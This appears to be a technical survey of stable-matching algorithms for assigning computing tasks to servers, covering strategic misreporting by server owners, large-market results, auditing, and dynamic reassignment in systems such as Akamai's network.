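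| Task A drops | What happens to it | Tasks A gets |
|---|---|---|
| t2 | It displaces t1 at B, and t1 applies to A | t1, t3, t4 |
| t3 | It displaces t1 at B, and t1 applies to A | t1, t2, t4 |
| t4 | B rejects it | t2, t3, t5 |

A server can gain by lying only if a chain from some set of its held tasks returns to it. Even then it may not gain, because the task that comes back could be a poor one. A server with ten slots has only 1,024 sets of held tasks to check, however many tasks are in the system. Chains often end at a free slot elsewhere, so in a large system most servers may have little to gain by lying.

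An operator can run this check on the submitted lists to see which servers could have gained by lying, assuming those lists are honest, but cannot use it to tell which servers have already lied.

### Effects on other tasks and servers

In the two-server example, A's lie helps B, moves t1 and t3 from their first choices to their second, and leaves the other tasks where they were. Ashlagi and Klijn (2010), in *Manipulability in Matching Markets*, proved that when tasks make the offers and each server has one slot, a lie that leaves the lying server no worse off harms no other server and helps no task. Truncation has the same effect on the others at any capacity, even when it leaves the liar worse off.

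Dropping tasks from the middle of a list can have different effects. In Ashlagi and Klijn's example, two servers have two slots each. Server A ranks t1, t2, t3, t4, and B ranks t4, t2, t3, t1. Task t1 prefers B, and the others prefer A. With truthful lists, A gets t2 and t3, and B gets t1 and t4. If A drops t2 and t3 from its list, A gets t1 and t4, and B gets t2 and t3.

Both owners prefer having t1 and t4 to having t2 and t3, so A gains at B's expense. The owner of t4 gains too, since t4 moves from B to A. An operator therefore can't count on other server owners to tolerate a lie, or on task owners to complain about it.

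### Defences and their costs

**Fixed rankings.** The operator can rank the tasks for each server by a published formula, so that the server's owner cannot drop t3 from the list. Many school systems do something similar. Haeringer and Iehlé note that schools' rankings usually come from political or administrative decisions, which is why economists call them priorities instead of preferences. A fixed formula may leave out drawbacks that only the owner knows about, such as wear on an old disk, and an owner who is independent of the operator may refuse the assigned tasks. Owners can still falsify the formula's inputs, hide capacity or make private deals.

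**Measured capacity.** BARGAIN-MATCH sets a server's capacity to its number of idle cores, which software on the machine could count. This stops simple underreporting, provided the owner cannot tamper with the software. An owner could still keep cores busy with pointless work, and an idle core may be unavailable for a good reason, such as planned maintenance. The operator needs a rule for such exceptions, which owners may abuse. Owners can also achieve anything that hiding capacity would by dropping tasks from their rankings, so measuring capacity is worthwhile mainly when the operator also fixes the rankings.

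If every server ranks the tasks in the same order, a rejected task can displace only lower-ranked tasks, so no chain can bring a server a better task than the one it turned away. If B used A's ranking in the two-server example, t3 could not displace t1 and the lie would fail.

Owners who agree on the ranking of tasks also gain nothing by hiding capacity. *Games of capacity manipulation in hospital-intern markets*, by Konishi and Ünver (2006), shows that reporting true capacity is a dominant strategy for them. With a common ranking, the tasks in effect take turns choosing a server, so a server that hides a slot gets the same tasks as before, minus the last one to choose it. Hiding a slot doesn't help even if the operator imposed the ranking and the owner disagrees with it, as long as the owner prefers every task to an empty slot.

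A common ranking, however, ignores differences between servers. A server with a graphics processor cannot rank graphics tasks first unless every other server does too, and every server ranks the same tasks last.

**Acyclic priorities.** Romero-Medina and Triossi weaken this condition, requiring only that priorities contain no cycle of any length. A cycle exists if servers and tasks can be placed alternately around a circle so that each server accepts both neighbouring tasks and prefers the clockwise one. For example, servers A and B form a cycle with t1 and t3, because A ranks t1 above t3 and B ranks t3 above t1.

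When every server accepts every task, acyclic priorities are the same as a common ranking, so the weaker condition, acyclicity, helps only if servers accept different tasks. For example, graphics servers could share one ranking and storage servers another if no task is acceptable to both groups. But then, when one group is full, its tasks cannot use spare slots in the other.

Romero-Medina and Triossi also show that a cycle among the servers is harmless unless it is part of a double cycle, in which every server and task on the circle prefers its clockwise neighbour to its other neighbour. If there is no double cycle, there is only one stable matching and no server gains by hiding capacity, whichever stable procedure the operator uses. The two-server example has a double cycle, which runs clockwise through A, t1, B and t3. An operator who fixes the servers' rankings cannot rule out double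 cycles in advance, since they also depend on what the tasks report. But if all tasks rank the servers in the same order, perhaps by speed, no double cycle can form.

Under immediate acceptance, servers gain nothing by misreporting their lists or capacities, as Kojima and Pathak note. B cannot drop t1 after accepting it, so turning away t3 does not send t1 to A. But task owners have reason to lie, and the result may be unstable.

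Checking that tasks are real also matters, because a server's owner can gain by submitting fake ones even if the server's list and capacity are truthful. Afacan (2014) studies the same manipulation by schools that enter fictitious students. In the two-server example, suppose A's owner submits a fake task that applies to B, and B ranks it first. The fake task displaces t1, which goes to A and pushes out t4. Server A then has its three favourite tasks, and B's only slot goes to a task that does not exist. Requiring a deposit or a verified customer for each task would discourage this, but it would inconvenience honest users somewhat.

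### When every server misreports

So far, only one server's report has been false. If all owners choose their reports strategically, the natural outcome to look for is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports where no participant can gain by changing only their own.

Roth observed that any assignment in which all partners are acceptable to each other can be an equilibrium, even if the assignment is unstable. If every task and server lists only its assigned partners, no task or server can gain by adding a name, because no other partner will accept the offer. When tasks make the offers, they have no good reason to report such lists, so most later work assumes that tasks report truthfully and only servers misreport.

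Even then, the result can be unstable. In the two-server example, suppose A drops t3 and B is truthful. B gets its first choice, so it cannot do better. A would prefer only the set t1, t2 and t3, which it cannot get because t1 ranks B above A and B would accept t1. These reports are therefore an equilibrium, but t3 and A still form a blocking pair under the true lists.

In another equilibrium, A lists only t2, t3 and t4, and B lists only t1. This produces the true stable matching, although both servers prefer the first equilibrium. *Equilibria under deferred acceptance* (Jaramillo, Kayı and Klijn, 2013) proves that every stable matching is the result of some equilibrium of this kind. It also shows that the rural hospitals theorem does not extend to equilibria. Two equilibria can fill different numbers of slots, so strategic reporting can change how many tasks are assigned as well as where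 they go.

Stability is again easier to guarantee when each server has one slot. If the tasks report truthfully and make the offers, every equilibrium among these servers produces a matching that is stable under the true lists. *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2020) cites a result by Gale and Sotomayor that if all the receivers of offers cut their lists at the right point, each gets its best stable partner. The servers can therefore obtain the server-optimal matching, and the tasks lose the advantage of making the offers.

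Equilibria in which owners report only capacities can also be unstable. This happens in Gale and Shapley's smallest example if both servers have two slots and make the offers. If both owners tell the truth, each server gets its second choice, and neither owner can gain by hiding a slot while the other tells the truth. If both report one slot, each server gets its first choice, and neither owner can gain by revealing the other slot. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but the second is unstable because each server has a hidden empty slot that the other server's task would prefer to its current one.

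Romero-Medina and Triossi proved that in any such unstable equilibrium, under either version of deferred acceptance, every server in a blocking pair is strictly better off than if it had reported its true capacity. Showing the blocking pairs to these servers' owners would therefore not persuade them to open their hidden slots.

Konishi and Ünver showed that some markets have no equilibrium in which each owner settles on one capacity. If the operator reruns the matching every few minutes, owners in these markets could keep changing their declared capacities even when the tasks and hardware stay the same.

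## Estimating how many servers could gain by misreporting

A server can sometimes gain by misreporting under every stable procedure, but such cases may be rare. Kojima and Pathak proved that almost no server can gain in large systems of a certain kind when the tasks make the offers.

### The large-market theorem

The model has n servers, each with its own popularity, which is the probability that a random draw picks it. Each task builds its preference list by drawing servers one after another, ignoring repeats, until it has k of them. The theorem needs four conditions as n grows:

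- The list length k stays the same.
- No server's capacity exceeds some fixed limit.
- The number of tasks grows at most in proportion to the number of servers.
- Every server accepts every task, though it may rank them in any order.

The expected share of servers that could gain by misreporting, when everyone else is truthful, then tends to zero. Misreporting here includes submitting a false list, hiding capacity, or both. The share is an upper bound on how many could gain in practice, because it includes every server that could gain if its owner knew all the lists in the system.

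Misreporting rarely helps a server because the rejection chain it starts usually ends at another server. A server can gain only if turning away a task eventually brings it a new application. When lists are short, many servers still have free slots at the end of the truthful run. A server with a free slot takes the task without rejecting another, which ends the chain. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 equally popular servers have free slots. Each application in the chain is then about 100 times as likely to reach one of them as to reach the misreporting server, so the chain returns to that server at most about once in 101 attempts. The odds fall further as the number of servers with free slots grows.

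The theorem concerns the share of servers that can gain by misreporting, so a large system may still contain a few. *On the Susceptibility of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm* (2015) found in simulations that at least one college could gain in a significant fraction of markets. Both results can hold because a small share of a large system can still include at least one server. If each of 1,000 servers had an independent 0.5% chance of being able to gain, the average number would be five, and more than 99% of such systems would have at least one.

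### Evidence from medical matching

In 1999, Roth and Peranson estimated how many hospital programmes could have gained by misreporting in the American residency match. They used the lists submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, when 3,000 to 4,000 programmes took part each year.

Testing each programme separately would have taken too much computing, so the researchers tested them all together. They removed from every programme's list the lowest-ranked applicant it had been matched with and everyone ranked below, then ran the match again. Programmes that did no better got their full lists back, and the researchers repeated the test with the rest until the group stopped shrinking. Some programmes in the final group may have gained only because others had cut their lists, so the size of the group is an upper limit on how many could gain by acting alone.

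With applicants making the offers, at most 18 to 36 programmes, depending on the year, could have gained by misreporting their preferences. A further check of the 1995 data lowered that year's limit from 36 to 22. In a similar test, at most 32 programmes in any year could have gained by hiding capacity. Kojima and Pathak summarise these results as showing that fewer than 1% of programmes could gain.

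These tests did not cover lies that drop applicants from the middle of a list, so the true share that stood to gain by misreporting could be higher. The submitted lists might also have been strategic already, leaving no easy gains for the tests to find.

To test that second possibility, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew the true preferences and every programme had one place. In such markets, a programme can gain only if its partner depends on which side makes the offers.

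| Applicants and places | Programmes each applicant lists | Applicants whose match depends on which side makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 15 | Under 0.1% |
| About 100 | 10 | About 2% |
| 1,000 | All | Over 90% |

The first row resembles the residency match, so the small numbers in the real data are probably not caused by earlier misreporting. The second row resembles the separate match for thoracic surgeons, which had about 100 positions. In that match, two programmes could have gained by misreporting in each of two years, and none could have in the other three years studied. The last row shows that a large market does not by itself prevent such gains when lists are long.

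### Two very popular servers

The few servers that can still gain may be the most popular ones. In Kojima and Pathak's example, each draw picks servers A and B with probability 1/3 each, and the other n − 2 servers share the remaining third. A ranks t2 first and t1 second, while B ranks t1 first and t2 second.

The chance that t1 lists A first and B second is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. The chance that t2 lists B first and A second is also 1/6, so both happen with probability 1/36. When they do, A gets t1 and B gets t2. If A rejects t1, t1 applies to B and displaces t2. Then t2 applies to A, and A gets its first choice.

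This probability is the same with ten servers or a million, because A and B attract the same share of applications however many other servers there are. But it is only the chance that an opportunity to gain by misreporting exists. An owner who cannot see the tasks' lists might reject t1 and end up with something worse.

Kojima and Pathak rule out such cases with a condition called sufficient thickness. It requires that, as the system grows, the expected number of servers meeting two criteria grows without limit: their popularity is within some fixed factor of the most popular server's, and they appear on fewer lists than they have slots. A chain is then likely to reach a free slot before it reaches even the most popular server. In the example, A is n − 2 times as popular as an ordinary server, so the condition fails.

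In a thick system that also meets the four earlier conditions, truthful reporting by all servers is an approximate equilibrium. For any amount, however small, no server in a large enough system can raise its expected payoff by more than that amount if it alone misreports. A system is thick if its servers are equally popular, or if the most popular server is never more than, say, ten times as popular as the median one.

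### How well computing systems fit the conditions

Short lists are realistic where each task can use only a few nearby servers. But in BARGAIN-MATCH, the system for vehicles and roadside servers, every task ranks all 31 options.

Tasks in the same place also tend to list the same servers, whereas the basic model draws each list independently from one set of popularities. Kojima and Pathak extend their results to several groups of applicants with different tastes. In New York, for example, more than 80% of applicants put a school in their own borough first. The extension does not help if the system is split into many separate neighbourhoods. A city with 10,000 servers, in which each task can reach only the five in its neighbourhood, is 2,000 small systems, and adding more neighbourhoods doesn't make servers in any of them less likely to gain by misreporting. *A Direct Proof of the Short-Side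 Advantage in Random Matching Markets* (2025) also notes that local structure works against the usual shrinking of the set of stable matchings.

The condition that every server accepts every task often fails because some servers lack the hardware that some tasks need. The theorem still holds if many servers, though not all, accept every task. But free slots on servers without a graphics processor cannot end a chain of tasks that all need one. In an overloaded system there may be no free slots, and a chain then ends only when a task has no servers left to try.

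The limit on capacity is the hardest condition to meet. A server can start a chain by rejecting any task it holds, so a data centre with 5,000 tasks has far more chances to gain than a roadside server with five. If three such data centres run nearly all the tasks, a task that one rejects is also likely to go to another. The same concern applies to an owner with 300 of a system's 1,000 servers, even if each server is small.

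### A few large servers and very many tasks

*A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Azevedo and Leshno, 2011) models this situation with a fixed number of institutions (here, servers) and a continuum of applicants (here, tasks), so many that no single applicant affects the result. Each server gives every task a score and has a cutoff, the lowest score it accepts. Each task goes to its favourite server among those whose cutoffs it meets.

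A matching is stable exactly when the cutoffs balance supply and demand. The tasks that choose a server must fill its capacity, though a server with a cutoff of zero may have room to spare. Cutoffs work much like prices, so a popular server with few slots has a high one.

Under broad conditions, only one set of cutoffs balances the system, so there is only one stable matching. If the number of servers stays fixed while the number of tasks grows, the stable matchings of real systems all approach this one, so it hardly matters which side makes the offers.

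But a large server can still gain by misreporting. Azevedo and Leshno contrast their model with Kojima and Pathak's, in which each server becomes a tiny part of the system as the system grows. In Azevedo and Leshno's model, each server keeps its share of the system, and its choices continue to affect the others.

Azevedo (2014), in *Imperfect competition in two-sided matching markets*, works out how much such a server gains by hiding capacity. In a version of his main example, servers A and B have 1,000 slots each, and half of the 2,000 tasks prefer each server. Both accept any task. The scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a server's owner earns the total score of its tasks. If B offers all its slots, the results are:

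| Slots A offers | A's cutoff | B's cutoff | A's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 900 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 562.5 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 410 |

Hiding 100 slots raises A's earnings by 12.5%. A rejects the 250 lowest-scoring tasks among those that prefer it, and most of them go to B. To make room, B rejects 200 of the tasks that prefer B, and 150 of these score well enough for A to take them. If A hides 500 slots, the better tasks it gains no longer make up for the ones it loses.

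If both owners choose their capacities strategically, each offers about 944 slots. About 110 tasks then do not run, although the servers have room for all of them.

The size of the gain depends on how owners earn money. If every task also pays a flat fee of 1 unit, A earns the most by hiding only about 15 slots, which raises its earnings by about 1.5%.

Azevedo also gives a general formula for what one more slot is worth to server i:

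Pᵢ − Σⱼ (P̄ᵢⱼ − Pᵢ) × Mᵢⱼ × (−dPⱼ/dqᵢ)

Pᵢ is server i's cutoff, which is also the score of the task that would fill the slot. The sum adds up the losses caused by each rival j. When i takes more tasks, j has to lower its cutoff, and −dPⱼ/dqᵢ measures how fast. Some tasks on i that prefer j then move to j. Mᵢⱼ measures how many of these tasks are right at j's cutoff, and P̄ᵢⱼ is their average score at i.

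An owner has a reason to hide slots when this value is below the cost of running a slot. If a server is too small to move its rivals' cutoffs, the loss is zero. An operator can check this by lowering one server's capacity slightly, rerunning the procedure and seeing whether the other cutoffs change. As *A Continuum Model of Stable Matching With Finite Capacities* points out, the model's accuracy depends on the number of places at each institution, so it suits servers with hundreds of slots better than those with four.

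### Spare slots and imbalance

Long lists let fewer servers gain by misreporting when the numbers of tasks and servers differ. *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets* (Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno, 2017) studies one-slot servers and complete random lists. With equal numbers of tasks and servers, nearly every participant in a large market has several possible stable partners. Adding one server leaves almost all participants with only one possible stable partner. In a market of 1,000 tasks and 1,001 servers, the average task gets about its 7th choice and the average matched server about its 145th, whichever side makes the offers.

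The rural hospitals theorem implies that the same server is empty in every stable matching, so chains can always end there. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that truthful reporting is then close to an equilibrium in large markets under any stable procedure. They also note that the short lists in earlier models leave many participants unmatched, so those markets behave like very unbalanced ones even when the two sides are equal in size. This suggests that free slots matter more than short lists do.

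The effect can persist when some participants are more popular than others. *Tiered Random Matching Markets* (2020) simulated markets with 1,000 participants on one side, 30% of them three times as popular as the rest, and between 990 and 1,010 on the other. When the two sides differed slightly in size, the vast majority of participants had a single stable partner.

An exactly balanced market with complete lists is much more fragile. Kupfer (2026), in *One Strategic Woman*, shows that one well-informed liar on the side that receives the offers can change the outcome for everyone. Kupfer's formulas describe very large markets, but for 1,000 tasks and 1,000 one-slot servers they give these rough figures:

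| | Average choice a task gets | Average choice a server gets |
|---|---|---|
| All servers truthful | 7th | 145th |
| One server lies as well as it can | 72nd | 48th |

Real markets may be less sensitive to a single extra participant. *The Competition for Partners in Matching Markets* (2020) reports that no known real data set shows a small imbalance making the smaller side vastly better off. It attributes this to participants considering only some of the possible partners. In its model, the two sides of a slightly unbalanced market do about equally well until the average list has roughly (log n)² entries, or about 48 for n = 1,000. An operator should therefore keep a reasonable margin of free slots, not just one.

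The set of stable outcomes can also stay large when the same pair can match on different terms. *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2020) studies this case in college admissions. The set may also stay large when servers offer the same task several speeds or prices.

### Auditing a run for profitable lies

An operator can apply the previous section's rejection-chain check to every server instead of relying on these theorems. After a run in which the tasks made the offers, the program has each server s reject every subset of its tasks in turn, starting from the finished assignment each time. It flags s if any of these rejections leads to a new offer to s.

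If no chain returns to s, its owner cannot gain by misreporting its list or capacity. Some dropping strategy does at least as well as any other misreport, so it is enough to consider dropping strategies. Without a returning chain, such a strategy brings s no applicants beyond those it had in the truthful run. It might lead s to keep a task it rejected in that run, but s already kept the best of those applicants, up to its capacity.

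Even if the chain returns to s, s may still be unable to gain by misreporting. In the two-server example from the previous section, A holds t2, t3 and t4, and B holds t1. If B rejects t1, then t1 applies to A and displaces t4, which applies to B. The chain has returned to B, but B ranks t4 below t1, so misreporting would leave B worse off.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra slot, so auditing 1,000 servers with eight tasks each means following 255,000 sets of chains, and auditing even one server with 100 tasks is impossible in practice.

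The operator can get the same flags with much less computation by having s reject all its tasks at once. Rejecting more tasks can only add applications, so if rejecting all of them brings s no new application, rejecting a smaller subset won't either. This takes one run per server, or 1,000 runs in total, whatever the capacities. Each run makes at most as many applications as there are entries in the tasks' lists, and usually far fewer.

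The same run can also show that some of the flagged servers cannot gain by misreporting. The program has s refuse every newcomer and records them, so the record includes every task that s could attract by lying. If s was full and ranks all the newcomers below the lowest-ranked task it was assigned, it cannot gain. This rules out a gain for B, whose only newcomer is t4, but not for A, whose newcomer is t1, A's first choice.

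The servers that remain flagged give an upper limit on how many could gain. To get a lower limit, the operator can count servers with a proven gain:

- Run the procedure with the servers making the offers. Any server that gets different tasks can gain by listing only those tasks. *General Manipulability Theorem for a Matching Model* (2022) states the general result that someone on a side can gain whenever that side does not get its best stable matching.
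- For the other flagged servers, drop some of the tasks they hold from their lists and run the procedure again. A server has gained if its new tasks are at least as good slot by slot, from best to worst, and better in at least one slot.

The second test is needed because A can gain even though both versions of the procedure give it the same tasks. For a server with eight tasks, the operator can try all 255 non-empty subsets. For a server with many tasks, the operator can start by dropping single tasks. These trials can miss a gain that also requires rejecting a new task, so the true number of servers that could gain lies between the two limits.

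Both limits assume that the submitted lists are true and that only the server's own report changes. The second assumption leaves out what Bailey calls strategic tanking. In Gale and Shapley's smallest example, the owner of server A could quote task 1 a falsely long delay, so that task 1 ranks B first. Task 1 then displaces task 2 at B, and task 2 goes to A. Server A gets its first choice even though its own list is truthful. An operator can look for this by comparing the delays that servers quote with the delays it measures.

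## Reassigning tasks as load changes

A single run of deferred acceptance uses fixed preference lists and capacities. But in a working system, tasks arrive and finish, servers fail, and measured delays change, so an operator has to keep updating the assignment without moving tasks more than necessary.

### Akamai's system in 2015

Maggs and Sitaraman described Akamai's content delivery network in 2015, when it had more than 170,000 servers in 102 countries and carried 15–30% of all web traffic. Akamai's software reassigned tens of millions of user groups every 10 to 30 seconds. It had to do this so often because network links can fail or become congested within seconds, and a news event can suddenly multiply the demand from some groups.

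Short preference lists make this pace possible. A group of users in Boston doesn't need to rank a cluster in Tokyo, and Maggs and Sitaraman suggest that ranking the best dozen or so clusters may be enough. The groups make the offers, which suits a company that sells fast delivery to users.

A new assignment takes effect through the domain name system, which translates web names into network addresses. When a user's device looks up a name, Akamai's name servers choose the cluster assigned to that user's group, and a second step picks a server inside the cluster.

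*CDN-Shifter* (Murillo, Hanafy and colleagues, 2024) puts Akamai's network at about 350,000 servers in 134 countries. *Routing-Aware Partitioning of the Internet Address Space for Server Ranking in CDNs* (2018) explains that Akamai measures delays for one representative of each group, then passes ranked lists of candidates to an algorithm that matches each client with one server region, but it doesn't explain how that algorithm works. In the talk *Optimizing Traffic Flow with Akamai* (2025), Akamai engineer Yeung lists network performance, server capacity and rules about cached content as inputs, but doesn't name an algorithm either, so Akamai may have replaced the 2015 method since then.

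### Estimated demand and lost caches

Akamai can only estimate how much traffic a group will generate. The processing and bandwidth that each unit of traffic uses are also hard to predict, and Akamai often cannot measure them until a cluster starts serving the group. If the estimate for a group is 20 units and the software assigns it to a cluster with room for 22, but the group generates 26, the cluster is overloaded until a later run corrects the estimate.

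Moving a group can also slow delivery in a way that the preference lists don't account for. Each cluster stores copies of the content its users request. If a group moves from cluster A to cluster B, B may not have those copies, and its servers then have to fetch them from a "parent" cluster or from the customer's own machines. Even if B would normally be slightly faster, the move may slow delivery for a while.

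### Oscillation and the "sticky" rule

Small changes in the inputs can cause many such moves. Take three servers with one slot each:

| Participant | Preference list, best first |
|---|---|
| Task t1 | A, B |
| Task t2 | B, C |
| Task t3 | C, A |
| Server A | t1, t3 |
| Server B | t1, t2 |
| Server C | t2, t3 |

The only stable matching gives every task its first choice. Suppose t1's predicted delay is 20 milliseconds on A, and its delay on B falls from 21 to 19. Task t1 now prefers B and displaces t2 from it, t2 displaces t3 from C, and t3 goes to A. A change of 2 milliseconds has moved all three tasks. If t1's delay on B goes back up to 21, they all move back.

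The same pattern works with any number of servers. *Almost Stable Matchings in Constant Time* (Floréen, Kaski and colleagues, 2008) gives a similar example in which swapping two entries in one preference list breaks up every match. Maggs and Sitaraman use the term "oscillation" for repeated movement between solutions, and consider it a particularly harmful form of instability.

Their remedy is a "sticky" assignment, which changes only when the difference in preference is large enough. One way to do this is to give each task's current server a bonus before sorting the task's list. With a bonus of 5 milliseconds, A's delay counts as 15 milliseconds in t1's list, so t1 stays on A and no task moves.

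The bonus creates a blocking pair, since task t1 would gain 1 millisecond on B and B ranks t1 above t2. But any pair that blocks under the true lists must involve a task that stayed on its old server and would gain less than 5 milliseconds by leaving, because deferred acceptance leaves no blocking pair under the adjusted lists.

A task can still lose its slot if its server's ranking changes slightly. To prevent this, the operator can give a similar bonus to the tasks a server already holds. Some servers may then keep a task that ranks slightly below one they turned away. The bonuses should be larger than the usual measurement error, and ideally about as large as the slowdown from refilling a cache.

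### Repairing an assignment after an arrival

Maggs and Sitaraman note that usually only a small fraction of groups need to move in each cycle. An operator can therefore keep the old assignment and work out only the changes that an event causes.

In the earlier six-task example, servers A and B have two slots each and C has one. Before t5 arrives, A holds t1 and t3, B holds t2 and t4, and C holds t6.

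1. Task t5 applies to B, its first choice. B already has its two favourite tasks and rejects t5.
2. Task t5 applies to A, which ranks it first and drops t3.
3. Task t3 applies to C, its next choice. C ranks t3 first and drops t6.
4. Task t6 applies to A, the last server on its list. A ranks t6 last and rejects it.

The repair takes four applications, while a full run takes 11. The order of applications does not affect the result of deferred acceptance, so the repaired assignment is the same as if t5 had been there from the start. If the old assignment was task-optimal, the new one is too.

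The operator can treat a failed server as one that rejects every task. Each task the server held then applies to the next server on its list, where it may start a chain of displacements. The new assignment is task-optimal if the old one was. But when a large cluster fails, thousands of chains may start at once, and repairing the assignment may save little work over recomputing it.

### Repairing an assignment after a departure

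A task's departure starts a chain of moves in the other direction. The server with the open slot goes down its list to find the first task that ranks that server above its current place. That task moves, and if it leaves a slot open on another server, that server does the same.

| Event | A holds | B holds | C holds | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before t5 arrives | t1, t3 | t2, t4 | t6 | – |
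| After t5 arrives | t1, t5 | t2, t4 | t3 | t6 |
| After t5 leaves | t1, t3 | t2, t4 | t6 | – |

When t5 leaves, A takes t3 from C, and C takes t6, which was unassigned. New or repaired servers can fill their slots in the same way. The chain must end because every move puts a task on a server it prefers. The result is stable because each server takes the task it ranks highest among those that prefer it to their current assignment.

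Here the result is also task-optimal, but that is not guaranteed. Suppose servers A and B have one slot each. Task t1 prefers A to B, t2 prefers B to A, and t3 accepts only A. Server A ranks t2 first, then t3, then t1, and B ranks t1 above t2. When all three tasks apply, t3 displaces t1 from A, t1 displaces t2 from B, and t2 displaces t3 from A. Tasks t1 and t2 end up with their second choices, and t3 is left unassigned.

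If t3's owner now withdraws it, no slot opens, so a repair changes nothing, but a new run would give t1 and t2 their first choices. Repairing a departure is sure to preserve only the server-optimal matching, because the servers are in effect making the offers.

*Counting steps for re-stabilization in a labor matching market* (2024) studies a way out of this situation. A worker in a stable matching that is not the best one for workers resigns, and the resulting chain of vacancies ends in another stable matching where that worker has a better job. In the example, if t1 gives up B, t2 moves to B and t1 can take A. A simpler policy is to repair the assignment after each event, occasionally run the full procedure in the background, and adopt its result only if the gains justify moving tasks.

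### How many tasks a repair can move

A repair can still move many tasks. With n one-slot servers, a new task can push the first server's task to the second server, which pushes the second server's task to the third, and so on to the end. When the new task leaves, the displaced tasks may all move back.

*Online Bipartite Matching with Amortized O(log² n) Replacements* (Bernstein, Holm and Rotenberg, 2017) studies a problem without preferences. Clients arrive one at a time and accept any server they can use, and the only aim is to serve as many of them as possible. If the operator always uses the shortest chain of moves that ends at a free slot, the average number of reassignments per arrival grows no faster than (log n)², where n is the number of clients. No method can guarantee slower growth than log n in the worst case. In stable matching, the operator can't choose the shortest chain, because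 the rankings determine which task moves next. The paper's bound also covers only arrivals.

Tolerance reduces reassignments in that problem too. Keeping the load on the busiest server as low as possible can take many reassignments per arrival. Bernstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a constant number per arrival, on average, is enough if that load may be up to eight times the minimum.

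### Running the procedure without a central program

Tasks and servers can also run deferred acceptance themselves by exchanging messages. Ostrovsky and Rosenbaum (2014), in *On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage*, proved that if n tasks and n one-slot servers each know only their own complete list, they must exchange at least on the order of n² bits to find a stable matching. The same limit holds for finding a matching that is only close to a stable one, by a measure of distance that they define.

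*A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (2014) proves that checking a proposed matching also takes on the order of n² bits in the worst case. Short lists avoid the problem. A group that lists 12 of 4,096 clusters can send its whole list in 144 bits, at 12 bits per entry.

The number of rounds may matter more than the number of bits, since each round must wait for replies. *A Few Shared Random Bits Suffice for Constant-Round Almost Stable Matching* (Chang and Chatterjee, 2026) summarises the known limits. When tasks and servers can contact only their acceptable partners, finding an exact stable matching can take a number of rounds proportional to n, even if messages can be any length. In a longer version of the three-task example, for instance, a distant task cannot know its final server until news of t1's change has passed along the chain. If messages must be short, the number of rounds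 can still grow roughly as √n / log n, even when any two participants are only a few steps apart and about √n blocking pairs are allowed.

Without a central program, a departure may also go unnoticed. *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2026) gives an example with two tasks that both prefer server A to server B. A prefers t1 and B prefers t2, so t1 runs on A and t2 on B. If t1 leaves without notice, B keeps accepting t2, and t2 can detect the departure only by applying to A. But if t1 is still there, A rejects t2, which loses its place on B for that round.

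In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the tasks run deferred acceptance, repeat the resulting assignment for a while, and then run it again. They repeat each assignment for more than twice as long as the time between the last two runs, so the runs become rarer. With K one-slot servers, the number of rounds with the wrong assignment is at most proportional to t* + K² log T, where T is the total number of rounds and t* is the round of the last arrival or departure. Chen and colleagues also proved that any protocol that recovers in time proportional to t* must have at least a constant times t* + log T such rounds.

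This guarantee suits systems that eventually stop changing, but Akamai's never does. After a million rounds without a change, a system may take on the order of a million more to detect a departure. Where possible, an operator should have servers report departures instead of having tasks test for them.

### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

A scheduler with a 10-second deadline may have to stop deferred acceptance early. The damage is limited and can be quantified.

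Suppose a task is waiting if it has no slot but still has servers left to try. All waiting tasks apply at once in each round, and the program stops after ℓ rounds. By the earlier stability proof, no blocking pair can include a task that has a slot or one that every server on its list has rejected. Any blocking pair must therefore include a waiting task.

The number of waiting tasks never rises, because each application either fills a free slot or causes exactly one rejection. If w tasks are still waiting at the end, each of the ℓ rounds produced at least w rejections. Since n tasks that list at most k servers each can be rejected at most nk times in total, w is at most nk/ℓ. *Local computation mechanism design* (2013) gives the same limit on how many matches are lost by stopping early.

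If each task lists 12 servers, at most 12% of tasks are still waiting after 100 rounds, and at most 1% after 1,200. In the six-task example, stopping after two rounds leaves t3 and t6 waiting, and each forms a blocking pair with the empty server C. After three rounds the matching is stable, although t6 still has one application to make.

Floréen and colleagues bound the number of blocking pairs directly. If every server has one slot and no task or server has more than Δ acceptable partners, stopping after 1 + Δ(Δ − 1)/ε rounds leaves at most ε blocking pairs per match. For Δ = 12 and ε = 0.1, this is 1,321 rounds, regardless of the number of tasks. The result does not fit Akamai well, because a cluster may be on the lists of very many groups, which would make Δ very large.

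Stopping early also keeps changes local. Information travels only a fixed distance in a fixed number of rounds, so a change in one place cannot affect matches further away than that, as Floréen and colleagues point out. In a long version of the three-task example, t1's change of preference would move only nearby tasks.

For lists of any length, Chang and Chatterjee found a method whose number of rounds depends only on ε. Each participant divides its list into about 1/ε groups, from best to worst. A waiting task applies to a whole group of servers at once, and each server considers all the applicants from its best group. The guarantee holds on average over the stages, so the participants use a few shared random bits to choose which stage's matching to keep.

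The expected number of blocking pairs is then at most ε times the number of acceptable pairs, a looser standard than Floréen and colleagues use. With 10 million tasks that each list 12 servers, an ε of 1% allows 1.2 million blocking pairs, compared with at most 100,000 under their standard. The number of rounds grows as log(1/ε)/ε⁴, and 1/ε⁴ is already 10,000 when ε is 0.1, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

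The operator can put waiting tasks on a fallback such as the cloud and resume from the same point in the next cycle.

### What repetition does to incentives

The theorem that task owners do best by reporting their preferences truthfully applies to a single complete run of the procedure. Stopping a run early, repairing an existing matching, or favoring a task's current server can each give owners a reason to lie.

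If the six-task run stops after two rounds, t3 is left waiting when its owner submits the true list (A, C, B). If the owner lists C first, t3 gets C in the first round and keeps it. A limit on rounds, like a cap on list length, puts tasks at a disadvantage if their lists start with popular servers.

Repair rewards owners who withdraw a task and submit it again. In the example where t3 withdrew, t1 is on B and prefers A. If t1's owner withdraws it, the repair moves t2 to B and leaves A empty. The owner then resubmits t1 and gets A, even though all the lists were truthful throughout.

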